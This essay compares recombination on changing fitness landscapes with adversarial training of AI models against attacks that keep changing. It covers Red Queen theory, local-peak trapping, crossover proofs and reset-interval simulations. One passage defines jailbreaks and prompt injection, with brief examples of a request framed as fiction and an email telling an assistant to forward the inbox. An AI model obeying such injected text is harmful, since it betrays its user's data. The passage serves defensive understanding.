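# Recombination in a changing environment as a model for adversarial training against changing attacks

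## Evolution on a fitness landscape and training against attacks

Recombination produces offspring whose genes are a mixture of two parents' genes. In adversarial training, a machine learning technique, developers train a model on inputs designed to make it fail, so that it fails less often on such inputs later. Biologists and computer scientists study the two separately and with different mathematics, but both fields deal with changing environments. Hosts meet new parasites, and AI models in public use meet new attacks.

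*Multidimensional epistasis and the transitory advantage of sex* (Nowak, Neidhart and colleagues, 2014) compares simulated populations with and without recombination. The recombining populations adapted faster at first and later got stuck, but they could keep their lead indefinitely if the environment kept changing. If something similar held for AI models, developers would gain from mixing their defences, and they would gain most when attacks change at one particular pace. Whether it does hold depends on what "environment", "stuck" and "mixing" mean for a neural network, which requires first explaining what they mean in biology.

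### Genotypes, peaks and sign epistasis

A genotype is the set of gene versions that an organism carries. In the simplest models it is a string of 0s and 1s with one digit per gene, 0 for the usual version and 1 for a mutated one. Nowak and colleagues mostly used 16 genes, which allow 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 genotypes. A fitness landscape assigns every possible genotype a number for its reproductive success. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1932, and it is still pictured as hills and valleys, although distance is not measured as it is on land. Two genotypes are neighbours if they differ in exactly one digit, so a genotype of 16 genes has 16 neighbours.

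Three processes move a population across the landscape. Mutation flips a digit in a few individuals. Selection then enlarges the share of the fitter genotypes. In the 2014 simulations a genotype with fitness $w$ and population share $f$ has, after selection, the share

$$f' = f \times \frac{w}{\bar{w}}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the population's average fitness. If half the population has fitness 1.1 and the other half 1.0, the fitter half grows to 52.4 per cent in one generation. Recombination comes last. Each digit of a child comes from one parent or the other with equal probability, so the parents 01 and 10 can have a child 11, which unites two mutations. Equally, the parents 11 and 00 can have a child 01, which pulls two mutations apart.

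Whether uniting or separating mutations helps depends on how the genes interact. The table shows this with just two genes, using illustrative numbers for three possible landscapes.

| Genotype | Fitness with no epistasis | Fitness with sign epistasis | Fitness with reciprocal sign epistasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 01 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

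With no epistasis, each mutation changes fitness by the same amount regardless of the other gene. With sign epistasis, a mutation helps or harms depending on which other genes are present. The fitness order in that column follows an example in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013). Mutating the first gene harms the organism if the second gene is 0 (fitness drops from 1.0 to 0.9) and helps it if the second gene is 1 (fitness rises from 1.1 to 1.3). A population at 00 can still climb to 11 if the second gene mutates first.

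In the last column, that route is gone. Each mutation lowers fitness on its own, but the two together raise it, which biologists call reciprocal sign epistasis. This makes 00 a local peak, meaning that it is fitter than every genotype one mutation away, though not necessarily the fittest of all. The fittest genotype, 11, lies across a valley. A population is trapped when it concentrates on a local peak and leaves it only very slowly. In their simulations, Nowak and colleagues counted a population as trapped once 70 per cent of its members shared the genotype of a local peak, and as escaped once that share fell below 50 per cent.

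Larger landscapes can have many local peaks. If fitness values are completely random, a genotype with 16 neighbours has a 1/17 chance of being fitter than all of them, so about 3,900 of the 65,536 genotypes are local peaks. Real landscapes are less random than that, but sign epistasis is "by no means rare" in microbes, according to the studies that *Polytopes, graphs and fitness landscapes* (2012) cites. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* looked for it in experimental data by finding "squares", each with an original DNA sequence, two single mutants and the double mutant, and sorting them by the kind of epistasis they showed.

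The number of such squares does not determine how many peaks a landscape has. Reciprocal sign epistasis is necessary for several peaks but not sufficient. A population may be able to change a third gene, make the two blocked changes while it is altered, and then change the third gene back, gaining fitness at every step. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026) adds that landscapes with similar amounts of reciprocal sign epistasis can differ substantially in their number of peaks. Likewise, finding two defensive measures in an AI model that each do harm alone but good together would not prove that training gets stuck.

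### The Red Queen, from extinction to sex

Biologists often discuss the benefit of recombination in a changing world under the name of the Red Queen hypothesis, but the name originated in work on extinction. In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen published "A New Evolutionary Law", with data suggesting that groups of organisms do not become better at avoiding extinction the longer they last. Van Valen restated the claim in 1979 in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, writing that in nearly all ecologically similar groups with available data, the probability of extinction had been constant within the error of the observations, though it differed from group to group.

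A constant probability of extinction means exponential decay, as with radioactive atoms. Of $N_0$ species that start together, the number left after time $t$ is

$$N(t) = N_0\, e^{-at}$$

where $a$ is the extinction rate. If half of them vanish in ten million years, half of the survivors vanish in the next ten million, however long they have already existed.

*Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)* (Solé, 2022) recounts Van Valen's argument that millions of years of adaptation bring a species no extra safety because a large part of its environment consists of other species. When prey become faster, their predators need better sight or more speed, and so on without end. The Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* likewise tells Alice that she must run as hard as she can just to stay where she is.

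Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, call the extinction law controversial and note doubts about the fossil evidence. Nautilus (2025) reported a University of Zurich study that drew on 20,000 fossils from the past 145 million years and found that younger species of sharks and rays were more likely to die out. The Red Queen explanation of sex does not depend on the law, because it concerns what happens among individuals within a species.

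Sex is an evolutionary puzzle because it takes two parents without doubling the number of offspring, so a lineage of females that reproduce alone should spread quickly. Lively (2024), in *The Ecological Hypotheses*, gives an example in which such a clone replaces a sexual population within 25 generations. Parasites may stop it. As the clone spreads, its genotype becomes the most common in the population, and any parasite strain that can infect that genotype prospers. Infection then reduces the clone's reproduction, while hosts with rare genotypes, which sexual parents keep producing, escape. In 1975 the botanist Donald Levin proposed that pathogens which persistently track their plant hosts favour recombination, and W. D. Hamilton suggested in the same year that the environmental fluctuations that favour sex come from living things. Graham Bell applied the name "Red Queen" to the host–parasite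 version in 1982.

Lively draws two distinctions that matter for any comparison with AI. First, parasites select against whatever is common, not against cloning itself, so a sufficiently varied collection of clones could do as well as a sexual population. Second, the parasites must respond to the hosts. If they changed their targets at random, Lively would call it a lottery, after George Williams's older idea that varied offspring are like different lottery tickets. By that standard, the changing environment in the 2014 simulations is a lottery, because the computer redraws the landscape at random moments without regard to which genotypes are common. Nowak and colleagues nevertheless present their result as agreeing with the Red Queen hypothesis, in the broad sense that organisms must keep adapting to hold their place and that this favours recombination.

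### Attacks on models, and training against them

An adversarial input is designed to make a model fail. The classic example is a photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice that cause an image classifier to mislabel it. Two newer kinds of attack target language models. A jailbreak is a prompt, usually from the user, that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a novel. In a prompt injection, the attacker is often a third party who hides instructions in material the model will read while working for someone else. For example, an email might contain a line telling an AI assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

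Adversarial training has a compact mathematical form, a minimum over models of a maximum over attacks:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{a \in A}\; \ell\big(\theta,\, a(x),\, y\big)\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair $(x,y)$ is an ordinary input and the right response to it, $A$ is the set of attacks, and $a(x)$ is the input after attack $a$ has altered it. The loss $\ell$ is large when the model responds badly, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. The goal is to find the parameters that make the average loss smallest when each input is altered by the attack that makes its loss largest.

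The maximum in the formula means that models are compared by their worst loss. Suppose model P has a loss of 0.1 under one attack and 0.7 under another, while model Q has a loss of 0.5 under both. P has the lower average loss (0.4 against 0.5), but the formula favours Q because Q's worst loss is 0.5 and P's is 0.7. The worst loss matters because an attacker who can choose between the attacks has no reason to use the one that gives P a loss of 0.1.

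In practice, nobody can solve the formula exactly for a large neural network, so developers alternate between its two halves. They search for attacks that work against the current model, either by changing images in ways that increase the loss or by having people or other models write text prompts. Then they adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on those attacks, and search again. The search can miss attacks, so training protects mainly against attacks similar to those it found. The formula also assumes a fixed set $A$, but attackers invent new methods after a model's release, so developers may have to repeat the training as new attacks appear.

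The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test cases in which an attack works. The model's robustness is then the remaining share.

### The proposed correspondences

The analogy pairs each biological term with something in machine learning. Each row below is a hypothesis that could be wrong even if the others are right.

| In evolution | In training against attacks | Hypothesis |
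|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Model parameters | Robustness depends on combinations of parameters, so a change that helps one model can harm another. |
| Environment (the current fitness landscape) | The attacks in use at the time | A new kind of attack changes which parameters do well, much as a redrawn landscape changes which genotypes do well. |
| Recombination | Mixing of defences, for example by averaging the parameters of several models | A mixture can unite strengths that no single model had. |
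| Diversity of genotypes | Variety among the defended models | Mixing helps only while the models differ in useful ways. |
| Trapping on a local peak | A defence that stops improving although better parameters exist | Against fixed attacks, mixing speeds up early progress and later makes it harder to leave such a state. |
| Reset interval ($T_r$), the average number of generations between two redrawings of the landscape | Average amount of training between two changes of attack | The pace of change decides whether mixing pays. |
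| Fitness | Robustness | Developers keep and build on robust models, as fit genotypes leave more offspring. |

The environment row combines two situations that Lively would separate. An attacker who studies the most widely used model to find its weaknesses resembles a parasite, while a new attack method that happens to appear in a research paper is closer to a random redrawing of the landscape. In the diversity row, a varied set of defences might do well without any mixing, as a varied set of clones might, so a fair experiment has to compare mixed defences with equally varied unmixed ones.

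On a fixed landscape, recombination's advantage is largest at time $t_{max}$ and has vanished by time $t_0$. Nowak and colleagues found that in a changing environment recombination helps most when $T_r$ is of the same order as $t_{max}$, which is roughly how long a population can adapt before it becomes trapped. If $T_r$ is longer than $t_0$, recombination becomes a handicap. Applied to AI, the correspondence in these rows predicts that mixing defences should help most when attacks change about as often as the defences would otherwise settle.

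Generations and training steps have no common unit, but the ratio of $T_r$ to $t_{max}$ is dimensionless in both settings, and the best ratio should be near 1. An experimenter could first train mixed and unmixed defences against a fixed set of attacks to measure $t_{max}$ and $t_0$, then vary how often the attacks change. The average lead of the mixed defences should rise with the interval between changes, peak near $t_{max}$, and turn negative beyond $t_0$. If the lead kept growing however rarely the attacks changed, that would count against the trapping row. The recombination row would be in doubt if the mixed defences had no lead at any pace.

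## Why recombination helps early and hinders later when nothing changes

The times $t_{max}$ and $t_0$ come from simulations in which the landscape never changes. Nowak and colleagues put two populations on the same landscape, one that recombines and one that only mutates, and subtracted the second population's average fitness from the first's. If the difference is positive at generation $t$, recombination has led to higher average fitness by then than mutation alone.

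### How the simulation works

Each genotype $\sigma$ has the fitness

$$w(\sigma) = X_\sigma + c\, d(\sigma, \sigma^*)$$

Here $\sigma^*$ is a reference genotype, and $d$, which ranges from 0 to 16, is the number of digits in which $\sigma$ differs from it. The slope $c$ is the average gain in fitness per step away from the reference. $X_\sigma$ is a random number drawn once for each genotype from an exponential distribution with mean $\lambda$. Biologists call this the Rough Mount Fuji model because it is a steady slope with bumps.

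The landscape has a single peak and no epistasis when $\lambda$ is 0, and fitness is completely random when $c$ is 0. When both are positive, the ratio of $\lambda$ to $c$ sets the ruggedness. From a genotype picked at random, one step away from the reference raises fitness with probability $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-c/\lambda}$. With $c = 1$, this probability is 82 per cent for $\lambda = 1$ and 70 per cent for $\lambda = 2$.

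The whole population starts at $\sigma^*$, the low end of the slope, which represents arriving in an environment it is poorly suited to. Each generation begins with mutation and selection, as described earlier. The computer then draws the number of individuals with each genotype at random around the expected number and rescales the total to the population size $N$. A good mutation can disappear by chance in this step. Finally, children of randomly chosen couples replace a fraction $r$ of the population. Each child inherits each digit from either parent with equal chance, which is known as uniform crossover.

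The main comparison is between $r = 1$ and $r = 0$. Populations usually had 1,000 or 2,000 members and several new mutants per generation, because recombination has no effect among identical individuals. The results are averages, typically over a few thousand runs. Nowak and colleagues also used two other measures: how often the recombining population was ahead, and which type became more common when both competed within one population. Both gave similar results.

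### A dip, a lead and a lasting deficit

On a smooth landscape ($\lambda = 0$), the recombining population climbs faster and reaches the only peak first. The non-recombining population catches up and ends very slightly fitter. The recombining population's small deficit, called recombination load, arises because it maintains more genetic variety at the peak, where every other genotype is less fit than the peak genotype.

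The outcome is different on rugged landscapes. The recombining population is behind for a few generations, then climbs faster and, if the landscape is not too rugged, takes the lead. Its fitness then levels off abruptly, well short of the highest peak, while the non-recombining population keeps gaining slowly, overtakes it and stays ahead. The same sequence appeared on NK landscapes, another standard model with adjustable ruggedness. The lead shrank there too as ruggedness rose, and eventually vanished.

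The initial dip is largely a side effect of diversity, which Nowak and colleagues measured by entropy:

$$S = -\sum_\sigma f_\sigma \ln f_\sigma$$

where $f_\sigma$ is the share of the population with genotype $\sigma$. If everyone has the same genotype, $S$ is 0. Four equally common genotypes give $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, but if one of the four makes up 97 per cent of the population and the others 1 per cent each, $S$ is only about 0.17. In the first generations entropy rises faster and further with recombination. Much of this variety consists of mediocre genotypes, which pull down the average. The best individual in the recombining population shows almost no dip.

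Something similar happens in real organisms. Parée and Teotónio's *Experimental tests on the evolution of sex and recombination* reviews experiments with the green alga *Chlamydomonas* in which sexual populations first lost average fitness and then adapted faster than asexual ones.

A recombining population travels some average distance from its starting point before it gets stuck. Its lead ends at $t_0$, which is roughly when the other population has covered the same distance. Nobody has derived a formula for that distance or time on landscapes like these, so $t_0$ has to come from simulation, as does $t_{max}$. Anyone applying the model elsewhere would need to measure both again.

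### Where the early gain comes from

Around 1930, R. A. Fisher and H. J. Muller described the main reason recombination helps early, now called the Fisher–Muller effect. Suppose two helpful mutations, A and B, arise in different individuals. Without recombination, the descendants of these individuals compete, and a lineage can acquire both mutations only if one arises again in a carrier of the other. With recombination, a carrier of A and a carrier of B can have a child with both.

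We can estimate the early benefit of recombination in a population of 1,000 with four new mutants per generation, where a particular one of the 16 genes mutates in 1 individual out of 4,000. If 100 individuals carry only mutation A and another 100 carry only B, new mutations among these 200 produce the combination AB about once in 20 generations. If everyone recombines, 2 per cent of couples pair an A carrier with a B carrier, and a quarter of their children inherit both mutations, producing five AB individuals per generation. Another quarter inherit neither, but selection soon removes them.

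A faster supply of AB does not shorten the whole process by the same factor, because AB still has to spread. *The Effect of Recombination on the Speed of Evolution* (2019) proves that, for two helpful mutations in a large population with a low recombination rate, recombination can cut the time until the whole population carries both by at most a third.

Nowak and colleagues also simulated infinite populations with eight genes, in which every genotype exists after the first round of mutation, so recombination has no new combinations to make. It still gave a temporary lead on the less rugged landscapes, so it must also help good combinations become common.

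Laboratory evidence for the early gain is good. In the experiments that Parée and Teotónio review, sex generally speeds adaptation to new environments, especially harsh ones. In one yeast experiment, it helped at 37°C but made no difference at a milder 30°C. When the experimenters raised the mutation rate, asexual yeast adapted less well, while sexual yeast adapted no worse. These experiments provide much less evidence of the later deficit. Yeast in such studies typically has sex once every 25 to 120 generations, far less often than the simulated populations at $r = 1$. Parée and Teotónio report mixed results in benign environments, including one loss of fitness with sex, but they attribute these results to weaker selection or harmful mutations, not to local peaks.

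The Fisher–Muller effect depends on A and B still being helpful when recombination brings them together. In *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) explain that recombination helps at first, while an adapting population crosses a relatively smooth stretch of the landscape on its way to a nearby peak. Once the population reaches the peak, recombination breaks up the variants that could have escaped it.

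### A trap made of two genes

In a two-gene example, lowercase letters stand for the usual versions and capitals for the mutated ones. The genotype ab has fitness 1.0, Ab and aB have 0.9, and AB has 1.2. Each mutation lowers fitness on its own, but the two together raise it, a pattern called reciprocal sign epistasis. The genotype ab is therefore a local peak, separated from the higher peak AB by a valley of less fit single mutants.

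A population without recombination can get from ab to AB in two ways. The whole population can drift to Ab or aB first, which is very unlikely if it is large. More often, a few Ab or aB individuals survive, one of them mutates again, and the resulting AB spreads because it is fitter. Recombination adds a third way, because an Ab parent and an aB parent can have an AB child.

The trouble starts when AB has to reproduce, because almost every available mate is ab. Let $f$ be the small share of AB in the population. Selection multiplies it by 1.2, as the average fitness is still very close to 1.0. Recombination then replaces a fraction $r$ of the population with children of random couples. AB individuals appear in a fraction $2f$ of couples (after selection, $2 \times 1.2f$), and a child of AB and ab gets both capital letters with probability ¼. The new share is therefore

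$$f' = 1.2f\left[(1-r) + r \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4}\right] = 1.2f\left(1 - \tfrac{r}{2}\right)$$

At $r = 0.2$, AB grows by 8 per cent per generation. At $r = 1/3$ it neither grows nor shrinks. At $r = 1$ it shrinks by 40 per cent per generation, although it is 20 per cent fitter than the rest of the population. With full recombination, a rare AB would have to be more than twice as fit as ab to spread. *Game changing mutation* gives an example at that limit, where the population's fitness is near 1 and the double mutant's is 2. A single new double mutant transforms the asexual population but leaves the sexual one unchanged.

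Park and Krug (2010), in *Bistability in two-locus models with selection, mutation, and recombination*, state the condition in terms of the share of AB copies that recombination breaks up per generation, which is $r/2$ here. A population can be trapped at ab only if this share exceeds

$$1 - \frac{w_{ab}}{w_{AB}} = 1 - \frac{1.0}{1.2} = \frac{1}{6}$$

which is the same as $r > 1/3$. Mutation pushes the exact threshold up a little, because it keeps supplying new AB individuals. It must also be fairly rare for there to be a trap: in this example, below 5 per cent per gene and generation. Above the threshold, an infinite population has two stable states, one around each peak, and never leaves the one it starts near.

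AB is much more likely to spread if it starts out common. Suppose recombination has shuffled the two genes until carriers of A are no more likely than anyone else to carry B. Mutation A raises fitness by 0.3 with B and lowers it by 0.1 without B, so on average it helps only when more than a quarter of the population carries B. When both mutations are rarer than that, selection removes them, even though AB is the fittest genotype. The simulations in *Rapid adaptation of recombining populations on tunable fitness landscapes* (2023) fit this reasoning. With high ruggedness and frequent recombination, the gene versions that took over tended to be those that were already common at the start.

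A finite population can get out by luck, but it may wait a very long time. Altland, Fischer and colleagues (2010), in *Rare events in population genetics*, derived how the escape time grows just above the critical recombination rate $r^*$:

$$\ln t_{esc} \sim N\,(r - r^*)^{3/2}$$

Recombination slows escape most in large populations, because the logarithm of the slowdown is proportional to $N$. If a population of 1,000 takes 100 times as long to escape as it would at $r^*$, a population of 2,000 with the same $r$ takes about 10,000 times as long as it would at $r^*$. Simulations of 67 million individuals agreed well with the exponent 3/2. Without recombination, the escape time grows only as a power of $N$.

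With 16 genes, a local peak has many possible escape routes, each with its own $r^*$, and a population is firmly stuck when $r$ exceeds all of them. To check this, Nowak and colleagues measured the fraction of trappings that ended in an escape within 500 generations, using their criteria of 70 per cent for trapping and 50 per cent for escape. This fraction dropped rapidly as $r$ approached 1.

A little recombination can have the opposite effect. In populations of 4,000, though not of 1,000, intermediate values of $r$ gave more escapes than no recombination. Altland and colleagues had found the reason in the two-gene model. If a population is small enough that most of the delay is the wait for the first successful AB, and the valley is less than half as deep as the final gain, modest recombination produces AB more often without destroying too many copies. In the example above, the valley is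 exactly half as deep (0.1 against 0.2), so recombination brings no such benefit. If Ab and aB had fitness 0.99, the best recombination rate would cut the expected wait to about a third.

This effect seems to matter little for overall adaptation. In simulations with the settings that produced the extra escapes, no intermediate recombination rate gave the highest fitness at any time.

### More diversity can mean less advantage

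Recombination needs differences to work on, but more diversity does not necessarily make it more useful. This is so even though, by Fisher's fundamental theorem, the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variation in fitness within it.

Nowak and colleagues tested the assumption by raising the mutation rate in populations of 1,000. Entropy rose in populations with and without recombination, but it rose more in those with it. Recombination's advantage grew on the smoother landscape ($\lambda = 1$), as expected, but shrank on the more rugged one ($\lambda = 2$).

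The likely explanation is that a diverse population finds very fit genotypes sooner, and on a rugged landscape such a genotype has a good chance of being a local peak. The recombining population converges on that peak and nearly stops adapting. On a smoother landscape, the best available mutant more often leads to still fitter genotypes, so the population benefits from its diversity for longer.

Increasing the population size led to the same reversal, this time by lowering diversity. If $N$ grows while the number of new mutants per generation stays the same, each mutant makes up a smaller share of the population and two rare mutants pair up even less often, so diversity falls. Recombination's advantage then became somewhat smaller on relatively smooth landscapes and larger on more rugged ones. So a developer who knew only how varied a set of defences was could not tell from this model whether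 mixing them would help, because that also depends on how rugged the landscape is.

Ruggedness on its own consistently reduced recombination's advantage, and both the size of the advantage and the time $t_{max}$ fell as local peaks became denser. On a rugged landscape, selection concentrates the population on a few high-fitness genotypes separated by deep valleys, so recombination has less to combine and the population gets trapped sooner.

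Adding genes makes local peaks rarer, because each genotype then has more neighbours that might be fitter. At $\lambda = 1$, adding genes increased recombination's lead and made it last longer. At $\lambda = 2$, the early lead shrank as genes were added, but a second lead appeared later in the runs with the most genes.

Real genomes have thousands of genes, far too many to simulate this way. Nowak and colleagues therefore looked at how far populations got before they were first trapped. At $\lambda = 1$ this distance grew in proportion to the number of genes, which suggests that trapping would hardly matter in a very large genome. At $\lambda = 5$ it grew only logarithmically, with each doubling of the number of genes adding about the same small distance, so trapping should remain important. The result therefore carries over to large systems only if they are rugged enough, and whether they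 are is also an open question for neural networks with billions of parameters.

### Trapping on measured landscapes

A model landscape might exaggerate the problem, so fitness values measured in real organisms are a useful check. *Exploring the effect of sex on an empirical fitness landscape* (2008) made the same comparison in the fungus *Aspergillus niger*, using two sets of five mutations, each in all 32 combinations. Both landscapes had several local peaks, and recombination generally slowed or prevented the move to the best genotype. At low rates, it sometimes sped up the move slightly, as in the two-gene model.

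A much larger landscape gave the opposite result. Moradigaravand, Kouyos and colleagues (2014), in *Recombination Accelerates Adaptation on a Large-Scale Empirical Fitness Landscape in HIV-1*, simulated evolution on a landscape estimated from about 70,000 virus sequences, covering 1,859 mutations and their pairwise interactions. Recombination sped up adaptation under a wide range of conditions, and did so more at higher recombination rates and in larger populations. It helped most in environments with antiviral drugs.

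This is not necessarily a counterexample, because the HIV study made its comparison at generation 100, and on the landscapes of Nowak and colleagues recombination is also ahead at any date between the initial dip and $t_0$. The HIV study stayed close to the reference sequence, where its fitness estimates were most reliable, and left out interactions among three or more mutations. Its estimates explained 54.8 per cent of the variation in measured fitness. The study is good evidence that recombination's lead can be large and last for at least 100 generations on a realistic landscape, but it does not show what happens afterwards.

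The effect of recombination also depends on chance, which plays a role only in finite populations. In *The Effect of Bacterial Recombination on Adaptation on Fitness Landscapes*, Moradigaravand and Engelstädter (2012) modeled landscapes with unfit genotypes on the paths to the fittest one. Recombination generally slowed adaptation in infinite populations, but in finite populations the Fisher–Muller effect sometimes outweighed this delay.

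### When recombination does not trap

Nowak and colleagues name two conditions under which their result might fail, one of which is weak selection. When fitness differences are small compared with the rate of recombination, no single genotype comes to dominate the population, and selection acts on each gene version separately, according to its average effect across many genotypes. Such populations should behave much as they would on a smooth landscape, though the 2014 simulations did not cover this case.

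The other is a modular genome, in which genes interact only within blocks and recombination passes on each block whole. Recombination then cannot break up genes that work well together, so its advantage could last forever. In practice, blocks would probably interact somewhat, so modularity would postpone trapping but not rule it out.

Where organisms mate and spread can also affect whether recombination helps. *Evolution at ‘Sutures’ and ‘Centers’* (Cooper and Kerr, 2016) simulated organisms on a 70 by 70 grid, evolving from 0000 towards the best genotype, 1111, with two lower peaks, 0011 and 1100, in between. When mates could come from anywhere on the grid, a little recombination sped up the arrival of 1111 and a lot slowed it down. When organisms mated and spread only among their nearest neighbours, every rate of recombination tested sped it up.

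Local mating allowed 0011 and 1100 to occupy separate patches, and their offspring along the border repeatedly included 1111. A new 1111 soon had relatives next to it to mate with, so recombination did not break it up. To test the effect of these nearby relatives, Cooper and Kerr used a two-gene landscape and, while the new peak genotype was rare, replaced its mates of the same genotype with random ones. Frequent recombination then again kept the population from crossing to the new peak.

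Their main landscape was a favourable case for recombination because they had designed it so that two lower peaks combine into the best genotype. They also tried the two fungus landscapes. Recombination with local mating never slowed adaptation on the one where lower peaks could combine in a similar way, but a high recombination rate still slowed it on the other.

The most striking results in recombination's favour are mathematical proofs about genetic algorithms, which are programs that solve problems by evolving a population of candidate solutions. Dang, Friedrich and colleagues (2016), in *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity*, studied a test problem called Jump, in which a string $x$ of $n$ digits with $|x|$ ones has the fitness

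$$\text{Jump}_k(x) = \begin{cases} k + |x| & \text{if } |x| = n \text{ or } |x| \le n-k \\ n - |x| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $n = 100$ and $k = 4$, fitness rises to 100 for strings with 96 ones, drops to between 3 and 1 for those with 97 to 99, and is 104 for the string of all ones. So every string with 96 ones is a local peak. To reach the all-ones string from there, a simple algorithm that only mutates must flip the last four zeros at once, which takes on the order of $n^k$ steps, or 100 million ignoring constant factors.

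Crossover makes it much easier to get across the gap. If two strings have their four zeros in different places, a child gets the right digit at all eight of those places with probability 1/256. Dang and colleagues proved that an ordinary genetic algorithm that makes every new string by crossover and mutation takes time of order at most $n^{k-1}\log n$. If the algorithm decides which string to discard using some rules that favour diversity, the bound falls to $n \log n$ for any fixed $k$.

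Crossover's benefit depends on the bit strings in the population having their zeros in different places. According to *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026), earlier proofs relied on mutation to create this diversity and crossover to exploit it, which led to a common belief that crossover doesn't increase diversity or even reduces it. Dang and colleagues showed that crossover followed by mutation can itself produce a burst of diversity. *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the $(\mu+1)$ Genetic Algorithm* (2023) proves that this diversity lasts for a time exponential in the population size, and *Achieving Tight $O(4^k)$ Runtime Bounds on Jump$_k$* (2024) proves that it comes close to the maximum possible. Crossover does not have this effect on every landscape. In the simulations of *Conflicting effects of recombination on the evolvability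 and robustness*, where many randomly placed genotypes were unfit, low rates of recombination increased diversity and high rates made the population contract.

These proofs do not contradict the two-gene trap, because Jump lacks the features that create the trap. All of its local peaks below the best string are equally high, so selection does not push the population toward any one of them. The best string also never has to reproduce, because the algorithm stops as soon as it finds the optimum, as *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out.

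Even if the algorithm kept running, it would not lose the optimum, because it adds one new string at a time and discards only the worst. In the 2014 model at $r = 1$, children replace the entire population every generation, and a rare AB survives only if its genes stay together. A program that kept a copy of the fittest genotype found so far would not lose AB at any value of $r$.

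## How a changing environment keeps recombination useful

On a fixed landscape, a recombining population stays ahead of one that only mutates until the recombining population gets trapped on a local peak and the other catches up. If the landscape changes before then, both populations are suddenly poorly adapted again, and the recombining one can build a new lead. In the second half of their study, Nowak and colleagues tested whether repeated changes can keep the recombining population ahead forever.

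### Redrawing the landscape

They added one step to the simulation. In each generation, the computer redraws the landscape with a small probability $p_r$. Every genotype gets a new random number $X_\sigma$, and a new reference genotype $\sigma^*$ marks the low end of the slope. The average number of generations between two redrawings, the reset interval, is

$$T_r = \frac{1}{p_r}$$

The intervals are irregular. With $p_r = 0.01$, their mean length $T_r$ is 100 generations, but about one in ten lasts 10 generations or fewer and about one in seven lasts more than 200.

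This step can be a hard reset, where the new reference genotype is chosen at random, or a soft reset, where it is a neighbour of the old one. The slope in these simulations was $c = 0.75$, so a population 14 digits away from the old reference gets 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 of its fitness from the slope. After a hard reset, it is on average 8 digits from the new reference and gets only 6. After a soft reset, its distance changes by one digit, so it gains or loses 0.75 and keeps most of its progress. Both resets also draw new random numbers, so most of the old local peaks disappear.

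The populations had 2,000 members and a mutation probability of 0.0025, which gives five new mutants per generation. Nowak and colleagues averaged the difference in fitness over generations 5,000 to 20,000, after it had settled. At $T_r = 100$, that period covers about 150 landscapes.

Under both hard and soft resets, the recombining population's lead no longer faded but settled at a level that depended on $T_r$. On a fixed landscape, the lead peaks at $t_{max}$ and vanishes at $t_0$. With resets, it was largest when $T_r$ was of the same order as $t_{max}$ and negative when $T_r$ exceeded $t_0$. Nowak and colleagues compare this to resonance in physics, where a system responds most strongly to a push at its natural frequency.

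Simple bookkeeping explains most of the match. At a random moment, the probability that the last redrawing happened exactly $t$ generations ago is $p_r(1-p_r)^t$. If a hard reset puts both populations back to a comparable start, the lasting lead is roughly the fixed-landscape lead $\Delta w(t)$ averaged with these weights:

$$\overline{\Delta w}(T_r) \approx \sum_{t \ge 0} p_r (1-p_r)^t\, \Delta w(t)$$

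Take an idealised lead that rises and fades as $(t/\tau)\,e^{-t/\tau}$, which is largest at $t = \tau$. For long intervals the average comes to

$$\overline{\Delta w}(T_r) \approx \frac{T_r\,\tau}{(T_r + \tau)^2}$$

and this is largest at $T_r = \tau$. The peak is broad. If the landscape changes twice as fast or half as fast as the ideal, the lead is only 11 per cent smaller, though at ten times too fast or too slow it is two thirds smaller.

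Unlike this idealised lead, the simulated leads eventually turn negative, which lowers the average most at long intervals and makes the best $T_r$ somewhat shorter. The same arithmetic suggests that $t_0$ is an approximate boundary. Even when $T_r$ equals $t_0$, the current landscape is younger than $t_0$ about 63 per cent of the time, so the sign of the average depends on the size of the later deficit.

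The initial dip in the recombining population's fitness also disappears when the landscape keeps changing, because the population is already varied after a redrawing.

$T_r$ has to match how long a population adapts before it gets trapped. The time it would then stay trapped is usually much longer, but hardly matters here, because a redrawing frees the population without it having to escape on its own.

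The difference in fitness between the two populations also peaks, but fitness itself does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average fitness at $T_r = 50$ is 8 with recombination and 7 without it, and that at $T_r = 1{,}000$ it is 10 with recombination and 10.5 without. Recombination helps only in the faster environment, but both populations are fitter in the slower one, where they have more time to adapt. Similarly, an experimenter who measured the robustness of mixed AI defences without comparing them to unmixed ones could miss the predicted peak.

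### Random change and steady change

In many other models, a changing environment favours recombination, but the kind of change differs. The environment can change at random, independently of the population, or its optimum can move steadily in one direction. It can also consist of enemies that evolve in response to the population. The pace of change that most favours recombination, if there is one, may differ among the three cases.

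The resets in the 2014 study change the environment at random. They can also represent movement through space, since a population travelling through a patchy world meets one new landscape after another. *The advantage of sex* (Pierre, Stoeckel and Wajnberg, 2022) simulates a more extreme case in which the environment changes every generation. Each individual has 50 genes and a trait equal to its number of 1s. Fitness falls as the trait moves away from an optimum, which is redrawn each generation from a normal distribution. Half of the 4,000 individuals start out sexual and half clonal, and the sexual ones bear the full twofold cost of sex.

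Whether sex took over depended on the size of the fluctuations. It began to take over in some runs when the standard deviation of the optimum reached about 8 units, the width of the trait range that suits one environment in this model. At 17.9, it took over in half the runs. Without any cost of sex, a standard deviation of 5.8 was enough. When the environment changed more gradually, with successive optima resembling each other, sex needed larger fluctuations to take over.

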